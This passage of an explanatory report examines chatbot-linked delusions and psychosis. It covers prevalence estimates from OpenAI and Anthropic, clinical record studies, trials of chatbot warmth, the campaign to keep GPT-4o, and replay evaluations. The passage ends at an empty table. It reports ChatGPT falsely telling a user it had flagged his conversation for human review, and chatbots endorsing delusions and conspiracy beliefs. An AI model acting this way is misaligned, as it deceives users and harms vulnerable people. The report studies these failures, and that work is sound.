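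### What users, families and doctors could see

A person in a delusional spiral is poorly placed to report it, and even someone who recognizes the problem may not succeed in reporting it. In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent more than 300 hours over about three weeks in a conversation with ChatGPT that convinced him he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. When he began to suspect that ChatGPT was reinforcing a delusion, it told him it had "marked" the conversation "for human review as a high-severity incident", which it had no way of doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later studied the whole transcript and found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. The company told him it had not.

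Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times, describing the harm and quoting the conversation. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports Adler's finding that the replies were largely generic or misdirected. They included advice on personalization settings, and nobody passed the case to the company's trust and safety team, even though Brooks had identified the problem correctly.

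Other users did not know there was anything to report. Jim, whom doctors had detained in April 2025, had been talking to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. According to the Observer, he found out months later that other people had been through something similar, when he came across an article about the founder of the Human Line Project in his new phone's news feed. Few people complained to the authorities either. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the US Federal Trade Commission had received seven complaints alleging that a chatbot had caused or amplified delusions.

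Relatives may notice that someone has stopped sleeping or talks about only one thing, but they can't read the conversations unless the person shares them. Doctors usually can't either, and each one sees only a few such patients. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, summarizes a *New York Times* survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and found that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them. Either clinician could reasonably have thought these cases were peculiar to their own caseload.

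Hospital records cover many doctors' patients, but they show chatbot use only if the patient mentions it and somebody writes it down. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) searched Vanderbilt's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". It found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 had experienced "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it.

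A Danish team ran a similar but larger search. According to PsyPost, it covered more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, and the search terms included 20 misspellings of "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Entries describing potentially harmful chatbot use became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that part of the increase probably came from staff becoming more aware of the technology, and that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". It is therefore impossible to tell from rising counts alone whether the harm is growing or doctors are getting better at asking about it.

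### What OpenAI was looking for

OpenAI was much better placed than any doctor to count these crises, because all ChatGPT conversations pass through its systems. In the spring of 2025 its investigators were not yet searching those conversations for psychological distress, although the company had already shown that it could measure distress.

Starting in late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran about 36 million automated checks on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They built *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, to do this (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). A language model read each conversation and answered questions such as whether the user seemed dependent on the chatbot, or whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The software stored only the answers, so no employee had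 to read anyone's messages.

Phang and colleagues found that most of the users they sampled had fairly neutral or practical conversations, while a small number of heavy users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a linked trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days, and those who used it most tended to show more signs of emotional dependence. The researchers concluded that studies need to look at particular groups of users as well as the platform as a whole. An average over hundreds of millions of people would look healthy even if a few hundred thousand were in serious trouble.

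OpenAI and MIT published their classifiers, but OpenAI did not commit to using them on ChatGPT, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (2025). Adler ran them on a sample of 200 messages from Brooks's transcript, and they marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with the user. He told Nolan that OpenAI had been able to detect this, but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." Because the test covered only one notorious conversation, it can't show how many harmless conversations the classifiers would flag, but it makes it hard to argue that nobody had the means to notice the problem.

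OpenAI also had software that looked for signs of self-harm. Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that it flagged 377 of his messages. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint puts the software's confidence above 50 percent for 181 of them and above 90 percent for 23. If so, OpenAI was scoring messages for signs of self-harm before it had anyone searching conversations for them. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the company later acknowledged gaps where a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", but a higher score would not have helped much if nobody was going to act on it.

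OpenAI began looking for more signs of harm after the summer of 2025. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. By November it was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and could alert parents if a teenager seemed to be planning to hurt themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May that adults can name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its software detects a serious risk of self-harm. A small team of trained staff reviews each case first and tries to finish within an hour.

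### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of a crisis on October 27, 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Johannes Heidecke's safety team analyzed a statistical sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 that August. The company decided what counted using detailed guides to sensitive conversations, which it had written and checked with outside clinicians. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* also did.

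| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Emotional attachment means signs that someone may be devoted to ChatGPT at the expense of other relationships, their obligations or their own well-being. The first row covers emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI considers isolated delusions less severe and did not start with them, so someone like Brooks, who had one elaborate false belief, might not be in the 560,000. Some people belong in more than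 one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once.

OpenAI called these initial estimates and warned that they might "change materially". The main difficulty is that a classifier looking for something very rare can be right about almost everyone and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 200 of every million users are in crisis, and that a classifier catches 160 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, or about 500 people. It flags about 660 people in total, or 0.066 percent of users, and about three quarters of them are false alarms. A classifier that missed most of the real cases could produce the same percentage. OpenAI explained this trade-off in a footnote but did not give error rates for its own classifiers, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.07 percent is more likely to be too high or too low.

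A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the total for the year is somewhere between 560,000 (the same people every week) and about 29 million (different people every week).

The most serious gap in the evidence on whether OpenAI corrected the harm is the lack of an earlier figure. The company measured how common these signs were only after it had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so nobody can compare figures to see whether the months of flattery raised the rate of crises or whether GPT-5 lowered it.

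OpenAI had over 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to its post *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the October rate, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. But the models had changed since October, and OpenAI did not update the rate in that post or in the announcement of Trusted Contact.

### A newer count from Anthropic

The most detailed newer figures come from a different company, Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe for several kinds of risk, including whether the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs about reality.

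On that measure, which covers cases where Claude confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information, 0.076 percent of conversations were rated severe. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were conspiring against the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In 0.048 percent of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it.

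OpenAI's 0.07 percent and Anthropic's 0.076 percent measure different things. OpenAI counted users by the state they seemed to be in, however well ChatGPT replied. For Anthropic's figure, Sharma and colleagues counted conversations by what the chatbot did, which is closer to a count of harm. But the model that rated the conversations was only within one step of a human's rating more than 95 percent of the time, and a one-step difference can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so the 0.048 percent would leave out a user who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again. For this reason, they think the true figure is probably higher.

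They also looked for a trend in conversations that users had sent feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise, particularly after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different people had started sending feedback. Even an unexplained rise gives a company a reason to investigate before anyone goes to the press.

### Why the case counts are so much smaller

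Journalists and support groups count people they can name. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote in November 2025 that the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. The Human Line Project had compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, most involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Audience Intelligence's summary of a BBC investigation gives the group's total as 414.

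OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania in a single week is more than 1,300 times the Human Line Project's 414 cases, but the two figures count different things. Most of the people in OpenAI's estimate might have become ill without ever using ChatGPT, and many may have received a sensible reply. The Human Line Project's cases are people who believe a chatbot harmed them, or whose relatives believe it did, and who also heard of the group and contacted it. The gap therefore doesn't show that the project has missed nearly all the victims, or that OpenAI's estimate is far too high.

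Cases that reach the press are an even less representative sample. In *JMIR Mental Health*, Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed news coverage of psychiatric harm from chatbots and found that it concentrated on severe outcomes, especially suicides of young people. A man who spends his savings on an imaginary invention and then recovers is less likely to make the news.

To calculate how often ChatGPT causes such crises, researchers would need to know how often its users have them and subtract how often similar people have them without a chatbot. Neither OpenAI's percentages nor the case counts include the second rate, and informed people disagree about how large the difference would be. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.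 That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, so it can't supply the missing rate either. That December, Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) fairly described the number of cases as apparently small, "although no one really knows."

### How large a test would have to be

A company can notice that a new version of its chatbot is worse than the old one without knowing the true rate of harm. It can give the two versions to similar groups of users and compare the number of crises. But because crises are rare, the groups must be large to reveal a difference.

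Suppose that with the old version of a chatbot 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and that a new version doubles this. If engineers give each version to 10,000 people, they should expect about 7 cases with the old version and 14 with the new one. A rough way to judge such a gap between two equal groups is:

*z* = (*b* − *a*) / √(*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number of cases with the old version and *b* the number with the new one. Chance seldom produces a *z* above 2. In this test *z* is 7 divided by the square root of 21, or about 1.5. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would split 21 cases at least this unevenly in about one test out of five. An engineer could therefore reasonably dismiss the result as noise, even though the new version had doubled the rate of psychosis.

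With 100,000 people in each group, the expected numbers are 70 and 140, and *z* is about 4.8. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests. Each group would be one in every 8,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025, so OpenAI had more than enough users for this test.

Real tests would be somewhat harder. If half of the 70 cases in the first group were false alarms, and the new version doubled only the real ones, the engineers would see 105 cases against 70. That lowers *z* to about 2.6, a weaker but still clear warning. A short test could also end too soon, because a spiral like Brooks's takes weeks to develop.

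None of this helps unless someone counts the crises. In OpenAI's A/B tests of the April 2025 update, a user who returned every day while becoming delusional would have improved the new version's results.

### Whether central logs make this harm easier to find

One objection to calling this harm diffuse is that a single company had nearly all the information about it. When a chemical contaminates drinking water, the utilities know who drank it and the hospitals know who fell ill, and connecting the two may take years. OpenAI knew which version of ChatGPT each person had used and for how long, and in many cases the conversation itself showed the symptoms. Chatbot harms should therefore be among the easiest diffuse harms to detect.

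I think the record mostly supports the objection.

The OpenAI and MIT study had searched millions of conversations for emotional dependence before the end of 2024. OpenAI published its estimates less than three months after GPT-5 came out, and Anthropic analyzed a week of December conversations in time to publish in January. Once a company decides to count such cases, the work takes weeks or months. Users, families and doctors were slow to see the pattern because the harm was spread thinly, but that is a much weaker excuse for OpenAI, which could search the conversations.

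OpenAI has a partial defense, since a company has to know what to look for. The five main categories in the 2024 study were loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem, and dependence, and they did not include delusion. This defense is reasonable for 2024 but weaker after March 2025, when Altman received the strange emails, which described what to look for.

Privacy is a better reason to hesitate. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and many would object to a company searching their conversations for signs of mental illness. But comparing two versions of a chatbot requires only totals of such conversations, which software can produce without showing anyone a message. Human review becomes necessary when a company wants to help a particular person, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact.

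Conversation logs also rarely show whether someone later went to the hospital, lost a job or recovered, and no classifier can fill those gaps. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, plan to work with Stanford researchers to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Each company also sees only its own users, so OpenAI could not have found Jim by searching ChatGPT's logs, because he was talking to Grok.

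Another drawback of central logs is that outsiders must rely on the company to count and to publish the result. Adler has argued that companies tend to disclose what reflects well on them, and Irina Raicu, director of the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, took up that point in discussing the October figures. OpenAI released those figures in a post announcing that its new model handled such conversations better. It deserves some credit for publishing them, since they led to headlines about a million suicidal users. But it chose when to measure and what to release, and it has not published a figure for the months when GPT-4o was the default.

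## When the harm is contested: disputes over cause, benefit and users' freedom to choose

OpenAI could accept an exact count of crises among ChatGPT's users and still argue that the people affected would have become ill anyway, that chatbots help far more people than they hurt, or that adults are entitled to take the risk. These arguments concern cause, benefit and values, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

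### Starting an illness, worsening it or attracting people who have it

A 26-year-old woman in the United States with no history of psychosis came to believe during long conversations with a chatbot that she could communicate with her dead brother. The chatbot told her she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescription stimulants, so her doctors had several possible causes to consider.

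The chatbot may have caused a psychosis that she would not otherwise have had, or worsened one that stimulants and lack of sleep had already set off. Or the illness may have come first and led her to talk to a chatbot for hours, in which case the long conversations were partly a symptom.

People prone to psychosis may use chatbots differently from others. In a survey of young adults, those at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but they were significantly more likely to use it several times a day. They were also more likely to describe the chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The survey was done only once, so it can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

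Whether chatbots cause psychosis, worsen it, or only attract people who already have it matters a lot for estimating how much harm they do, but less for deciding whether to correct them. If they cause psychosis in healthy people, a company has to worry about all its users. If they only worsen it or attract people who already have it, the company still has many users who are ill, and endorsing their delusions is a bad way to treat them. There would be nothing to correct only if the chatbot's replies made no difference to what happened to these users.

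### What the trials randomized

OpenAI and MIT studied how chatbots affect users' well-being. In November 2024, Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up on its website and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from very heavy users of its voice mode. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and slightly more distressed when its voice or personality changed. But people chose whether to respond. OpenAI also knew little about users' lives, so the researchers could not tell whether someone's conversations had become more emotional because of the model or because of something like a bereavement.

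*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the month-long trial that accompanied the survey. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and analyzed data from the 981 who finished. Each participant was supposed to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

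The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose partner left in the second week may well talk to the chatbot more and finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot was a comfort. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't account for a breakup that happened later.

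The randomized comparisons are also less clear than they look. People assigned to voice used the chatbot for about 6 minutes a day, compared with a little over 4 for text. The researchers adjusted for time spent, which undoes some of the randomization. This is because someone who types for 6 minutes, longer than most text users, may differ from someone who talks for 6 minutes, which was about average for voice. The differences were also small, at most about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale of dependence. More than 60 percent of recruits did not finish, which could also have made the groups less alike.

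Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly varied how warm the chatbot was. They used a *steering vector*, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of the openly available model Llama-3.1-70B. The warmest version joked, disclosed things about itself and claimed to have feelings, while the coldest was formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, about either emotional or political topics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later.

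The table sets out which comparisons in the two trials were random.

| Trial | Comparison | Random? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–MIT | Voice or text | Yes | Slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice, for the same time spent |
| OpenAI–MIT | Personal or freely chosen topics | Yes | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence with personal topics |
| OpenAI–MIT | More or less daily use | No | More loneliness and dependence, and less contact with people, among heavier users |
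| British | Warmer or colder chatbot | Yes | Stronger attachment to warmer versions, but no measurable difference in emotional or social health |
| British | Emotional or political topics | Yes | Slightly worse emotional health with emotional topics |
| British | A month of conversations or only one | No | Better emotional health after a month of political conversations, no difference after a month of emotional ones |

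The fourth row is the most useful for judging companies' choices because developers decide how warm a chatbot will be. It is good evidence that warmth makes people more attached, and that this does little to help or harm the average user over a month.

Neither trial provides much evidence about delusional spirals. Allan Brooks spent roughly 14 hours a day talking to ChatGPT for three weeks, while the heaviest user in the OpenAI–MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Both trials also lacked a group that used no chatbot. Participants in the OpenAI–MIT trial became a little less lonely on average and socialized less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

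Studies of people's ordinary use are more realistic than experiments but lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users had less contact with people. But someone who was already withdrawing from friends might show the same pattern.

### What psychiatric records add

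The Danish search of psychiatric records found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or feel less lonely.

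The researchers counted a case if chatbot use had "potentially" contributed to symptoms, which is a low bar. They stressed that the notes were not evidence of a causal effect, since nobody knows how these patients would have done without a chatbot.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) sorted 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use by the role the chatbot seemed to have played, using categories set in advance. They classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" in 18 cases, meaning that it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In 6 cases it had become the object of the delusion. Only 3 patients fitted the "catalyst" category, in which a chatbot sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. One patient fitted none of the categories.

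Yet 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who had used chatbots without apparent harm. These results are compatible if chatbots mostly worsen illnesses that have only just begun. Most of the patients had had psychiatric problems before, and 25 of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication. But the number of first episodes could also be high because doctors probably ask new patients more questions, and so are more likely to hear about a chatbot and write it down.

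Bergson and colleagues note that doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4o was especially harmful, but more than half of the study period fell after that date, and far more people were using ChatGPT by then. The researchers say their study design cannot establish causation.

Case reports tend to support the same conclusion as the Vanderbilt categories. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was not the primary cause of their patient's psychosis. They considered it one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behavior, engagement with treatment and deterioration.

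*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair description of what has been proved, but the three accounts are not equally well supported. In the clinical records, few people seem to have been well before they used a chatbot, and many people's symptoms seem to have worsened. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied show chatbots repeatedly endorsing delusions, which could plausibly worsen symptoms.

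### The companies' defenses in court

A court decides whether one product contributed to one person's injury, which is a narrower question than a researcher asks. In the case of Adam Raine, OpenAI denied that its chatbot had done so and said that a "full reading of his chat history" shows this (Carrier Management, 2025). The company mainly cited his earlier suicidal thoughts and the more than 100 times the chatbot had referred him to help.

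According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that if the death had a "cause" (their quotation marks), Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

These arguments may influence a jury, but they leave much unresolved. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it less likely that ChatGPT created the danger, but it is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT made the danger worse. The referrals count in OpenAI's favor because they show a safeguard worked at least some of the time, but they also mean that signs of danger appeared more than 100 times and the conversations continued. OpenAI presumably trained ChatGPT to suggest crisis lines because it expected suicidal people to confide in it, so this kind of use was foreseeable.

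Raine's parents have chosen the worst passages from the logs, as plaintiffs do, and OpenAI is right that a court should read the rest. Until that happens, neither side's account establishes what ChatGPT contributed to his death.

Character.AI's main defense against Megan Garcia's lawsuit rested on free speech and its users' right to receive it. If the court had accepted that defense, Garcia would have lost even if she could prove that a chatbot had contributed to her son's death. The case settled before the evidence on causation could be tested at trial.

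The speech defense shifts the dispute from harm to users' freedom. That argument applies more naturally to adults than to a 14-year-old.

### Evidence that chatbots help

The claim that chatbots help people needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that they harm them. If a grieving family's account cannot prove that a chatbot caused a death, the same limit applies to a grateful user's account of being saved by one. Brandon Estrella credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt. He may be right, but nobody knows what he would have done without it.

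The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, which means the average user ended up less depressed than about 66 percent of the comparison group. Eight studies of anxiety found essentially no effect.

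Another analysis, summarized in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, covered 18 studies with 3,477 participants. It found smaller but significant improvements in depression (0.26 standard deviations) and anxiety (0.19). Many comparison groups were on a waiting list or received only reading material, so part of the benefit may have come from getting any attention at all.

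Newer systems that generate their own replies have also done well. *The Digital Mirror* cites a month-long trial of 210 patients by Heinz and colleagues as evidence that such chatbots can reduce symptoms in the short term. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several institutions, loneliness fell more over a semester among people given an app designed to support well-being than in the control group.

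Companion apps can help too, at least briefly. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion than after watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and talking to a stranger helped about as much as talking to the AI. In another experiment, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen peer, though participants had briefly met the peer in person first, which somewhat favored the peers.

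None of this settles whether general chatbots do more good than harm. The developers of a therapy chatbot choose a method of treatment and judge the product by whether symptoms improve, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on which replies people liked and judged it partly by whether users came back. In a study closer to ordinary use, in which people discussed emotional topics with a general model, Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional health after a month.

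Small trials also measure effects on the average user, so they can miss the worst harms, which are rare. In an unusually direct comparison, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or neither in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. With equal groups, about 62 people would have used ChatGPT. If it caused a crisis in one user in a thousand, there would be a 94 percent chance that none of the 62 had one. A trial of this size could show that ChatGPT eased depression on average and still miss a harm that would affect hundreds of thousands of people across its user base.

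The benefits and the harms could both be real. If they are, a company would do better to ask which features produce each than to weigh the total benefit against the total harm, because nobody has shown that a chatbot must endorse delusions to comfort lonely people.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it retired the model in February 2026, users campaigned to keep it, using the hashtag #Keep4o. Some were grieving. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and wrote about crying all morning.

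Companionship was one theme among several, and not the main one. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment to GPT-4o in 402 (27 percent). Other users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and lost that effort overnight. Paying customers in particular argued that they had a right to choose their own tools.

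*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15 percent described experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. People also discussed notice periods, how quickly models were retired and whether the replacements were ready. A company could answer many of these ordinary customer complaints without keeping a harmful model.

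Users often called the newer models "cold", "robotic" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint by comparing generations of OpenAI's models, and concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, users were missing something else, possibly GPT-4o's readiness to agree with them. But a test of empathy may not capture what a person values after a year of conversations, and users are entitled to prefer a style that researchers can't measure.

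### Adult choice and dependence

There is a strong case for letting adults decide. They are allowed to drink, gamble and keep friends their relatives think are bad for them. A subscriber who found comfort in GPT-4o usually knew that it was a program, could cancel at any time, and was at least as well placed as anyone at OpenAI to judge what the conversations were worth. The evidence that GPT-4o harmed ordinary users is also weak, so many people would definitely lose something they valued if it were withdrawn to protect the few who might be harmed.

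This argument assumes that people keep using a chatbot because it is good for them, or at least because they enjoy it. Psychologists distinguish between *liking* something (getting pleasure from it) and *wanting* it (being driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while liking it less.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of a similar split. At the first conversation, participants rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, participants became sadder when their conversations ended, especially with the warmer versions. Those who had talked to a warm version were also more interested in having an AI companion in the future.

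In healthy friendships, too, enjoyment fades while attachment grows, but people usually come to feel better understood. In this trial, participants felt less understood over time, and the decline was fastest with the warmer chatbots.

Kirk and colleagues then classified each participant by whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. Twenty-three percent wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. That is close to what chance would produce, since about a quarter of people would land in each of the four possible groups if their ratings had drifted at random. The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, about one additional person showed the pattern. When the warmer chatbot also discussed emotional topics, there was about one additional person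 for every 11.

This supports a limited version of the claim that dependence weakens consent. Most participants did not show the pattern, and it would be insulting to treat everyone who campaigned for GPT-4o as an addict. Yet a company can't take continued use, or even a passionate campaign to keep a product, as proof that the product is good for its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* quotes a researcher who warned that a model trained for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement.

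Consent also depends on information. Subscribers using GPT-4o in late 2025 could not find out how often its users had crises, because OpenAI had never published a figure. Someone who believes a chatbot is conscious and will die when the company retires it is also not making an ordinary consumer choice.

The argument from choice is therefore strongest for adults who know the risks and can leave easily. It supports giving them options, such as a warmer style they can turn down, but gives a company little reason to make warmth the default. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, and that typical models released in 2025 were already more than halfway from Llama's normal behavior to that level of warmth.

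### When precautions do not need proof

Uncertainty about cause is a reason to study a problem, but whether it is also a reason to wait depends on what the precaution costs. Let *p* be the probability that a feature contributes to harm, *H* the harm that a precaution would prevent during the study if it does, and *C* the cost of the precaution over the same period. The precaution is worth taking when:

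*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that very long sessions contribute to psychosis. If they do, interrupting them would prevent 50 hospitalizations during a six-month study, so the expected benefit is five hospitalizations prevented. A reminder to take a break, shown only to people who have been talking for several hours, would be worth the interruption. If the study found no effect, the company could remove the reminder, and users would have lost very little.

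Suddenly withdrawing a companion from people who depend on it is different because it may do serious harm, and giving the companion back does not undo the distress, as Replika's users discovered. A company then has a good reason to wait for better evidence, or to withdraw the product slowly. But it needs to gather that evidence in the meantime and set a date by which it will decide. It also has to account for the harm waiting could do, since users may grow more attached and deaths can't be reversed.

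When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it could have taken a middle course by keeping the model only for people who already relied on it. That would have respected the campaigners' strongest argument while preventing new users from becoming attached, and OpenAI could have reopened access if its concerns proved unfounded.

Some precautions impose little burden because they apply only to people at high risk. The clinicians who treated the patient with substance-induced psychosis suggest discussing a plan with such patients to restrict chatbot access while they are acutely ill. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, accepts that knowledge is still limited, but argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that "we now know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

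Precautions can do harm that is easy to overlook. A chatbot that answers every sad message with a hotline number may drive away people it could have comforted, including some like the 32 Danish patients who used chatbots constructively. This risk is a reason to try a precaution on some users first and compare the results, but it doesn't justify waiting until researchers agree on whether chatbots cause psychosis, because the case for not endorsing a sick person's delusions doesn't depend on how the person became sick.

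## What the fixes achieved when successive models were tested

OpenAI says its newer models respond much better to people in distress. It never published the rate of user crises for the months when GPT-4o was the default, so outside researchers can't compare rates before and after each change. They use a less direct method, giving older and newer models the same messages and comparing the replies.

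### Replaying real conversations

The most realistic of these tests is *DelusionEval*, which came out in August 2026. Much of the team had worked on Moore and colleagues' study of chat logs. The test uses 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 people who had reported harm from chatbots. For each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored that reply but kept the original chatbot's reply in the conversation when they moved on to the user's next message, so every model was tested on the same conversations.

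Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply showed a given behavior. The 16 behaviors fell into five groups: sycophancy, delusion, relationship, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. The delusion group covered endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and metaphysical themes.

On messages that people had also labeled, GPT-5.1 agreed with the human majority 79.8 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.509. (The main text instead gives the figures for Gemini, which judged the earlier study.) A judge that is wrong one time in five sounds useless, but its mistakes are more likely to hide a difference between two models than to create one. Suppose it catches a share *h* of the replies that really show a behavior and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't. The gap it reports between two models is then:

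reported gap = (*h* − *f*) × true gap

With a judge that has *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, a true gap of 50 points would appear as 30. This holds only if *h* and *f* are the same for both models, which they may not be, because GPT-5.1 comes from the same company as some of the models it judged.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on the same conversations

The table compares three OpenAI models: GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version), GPT-4o (November 2024 version) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). The figures are shares of replies.

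| Behavior | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
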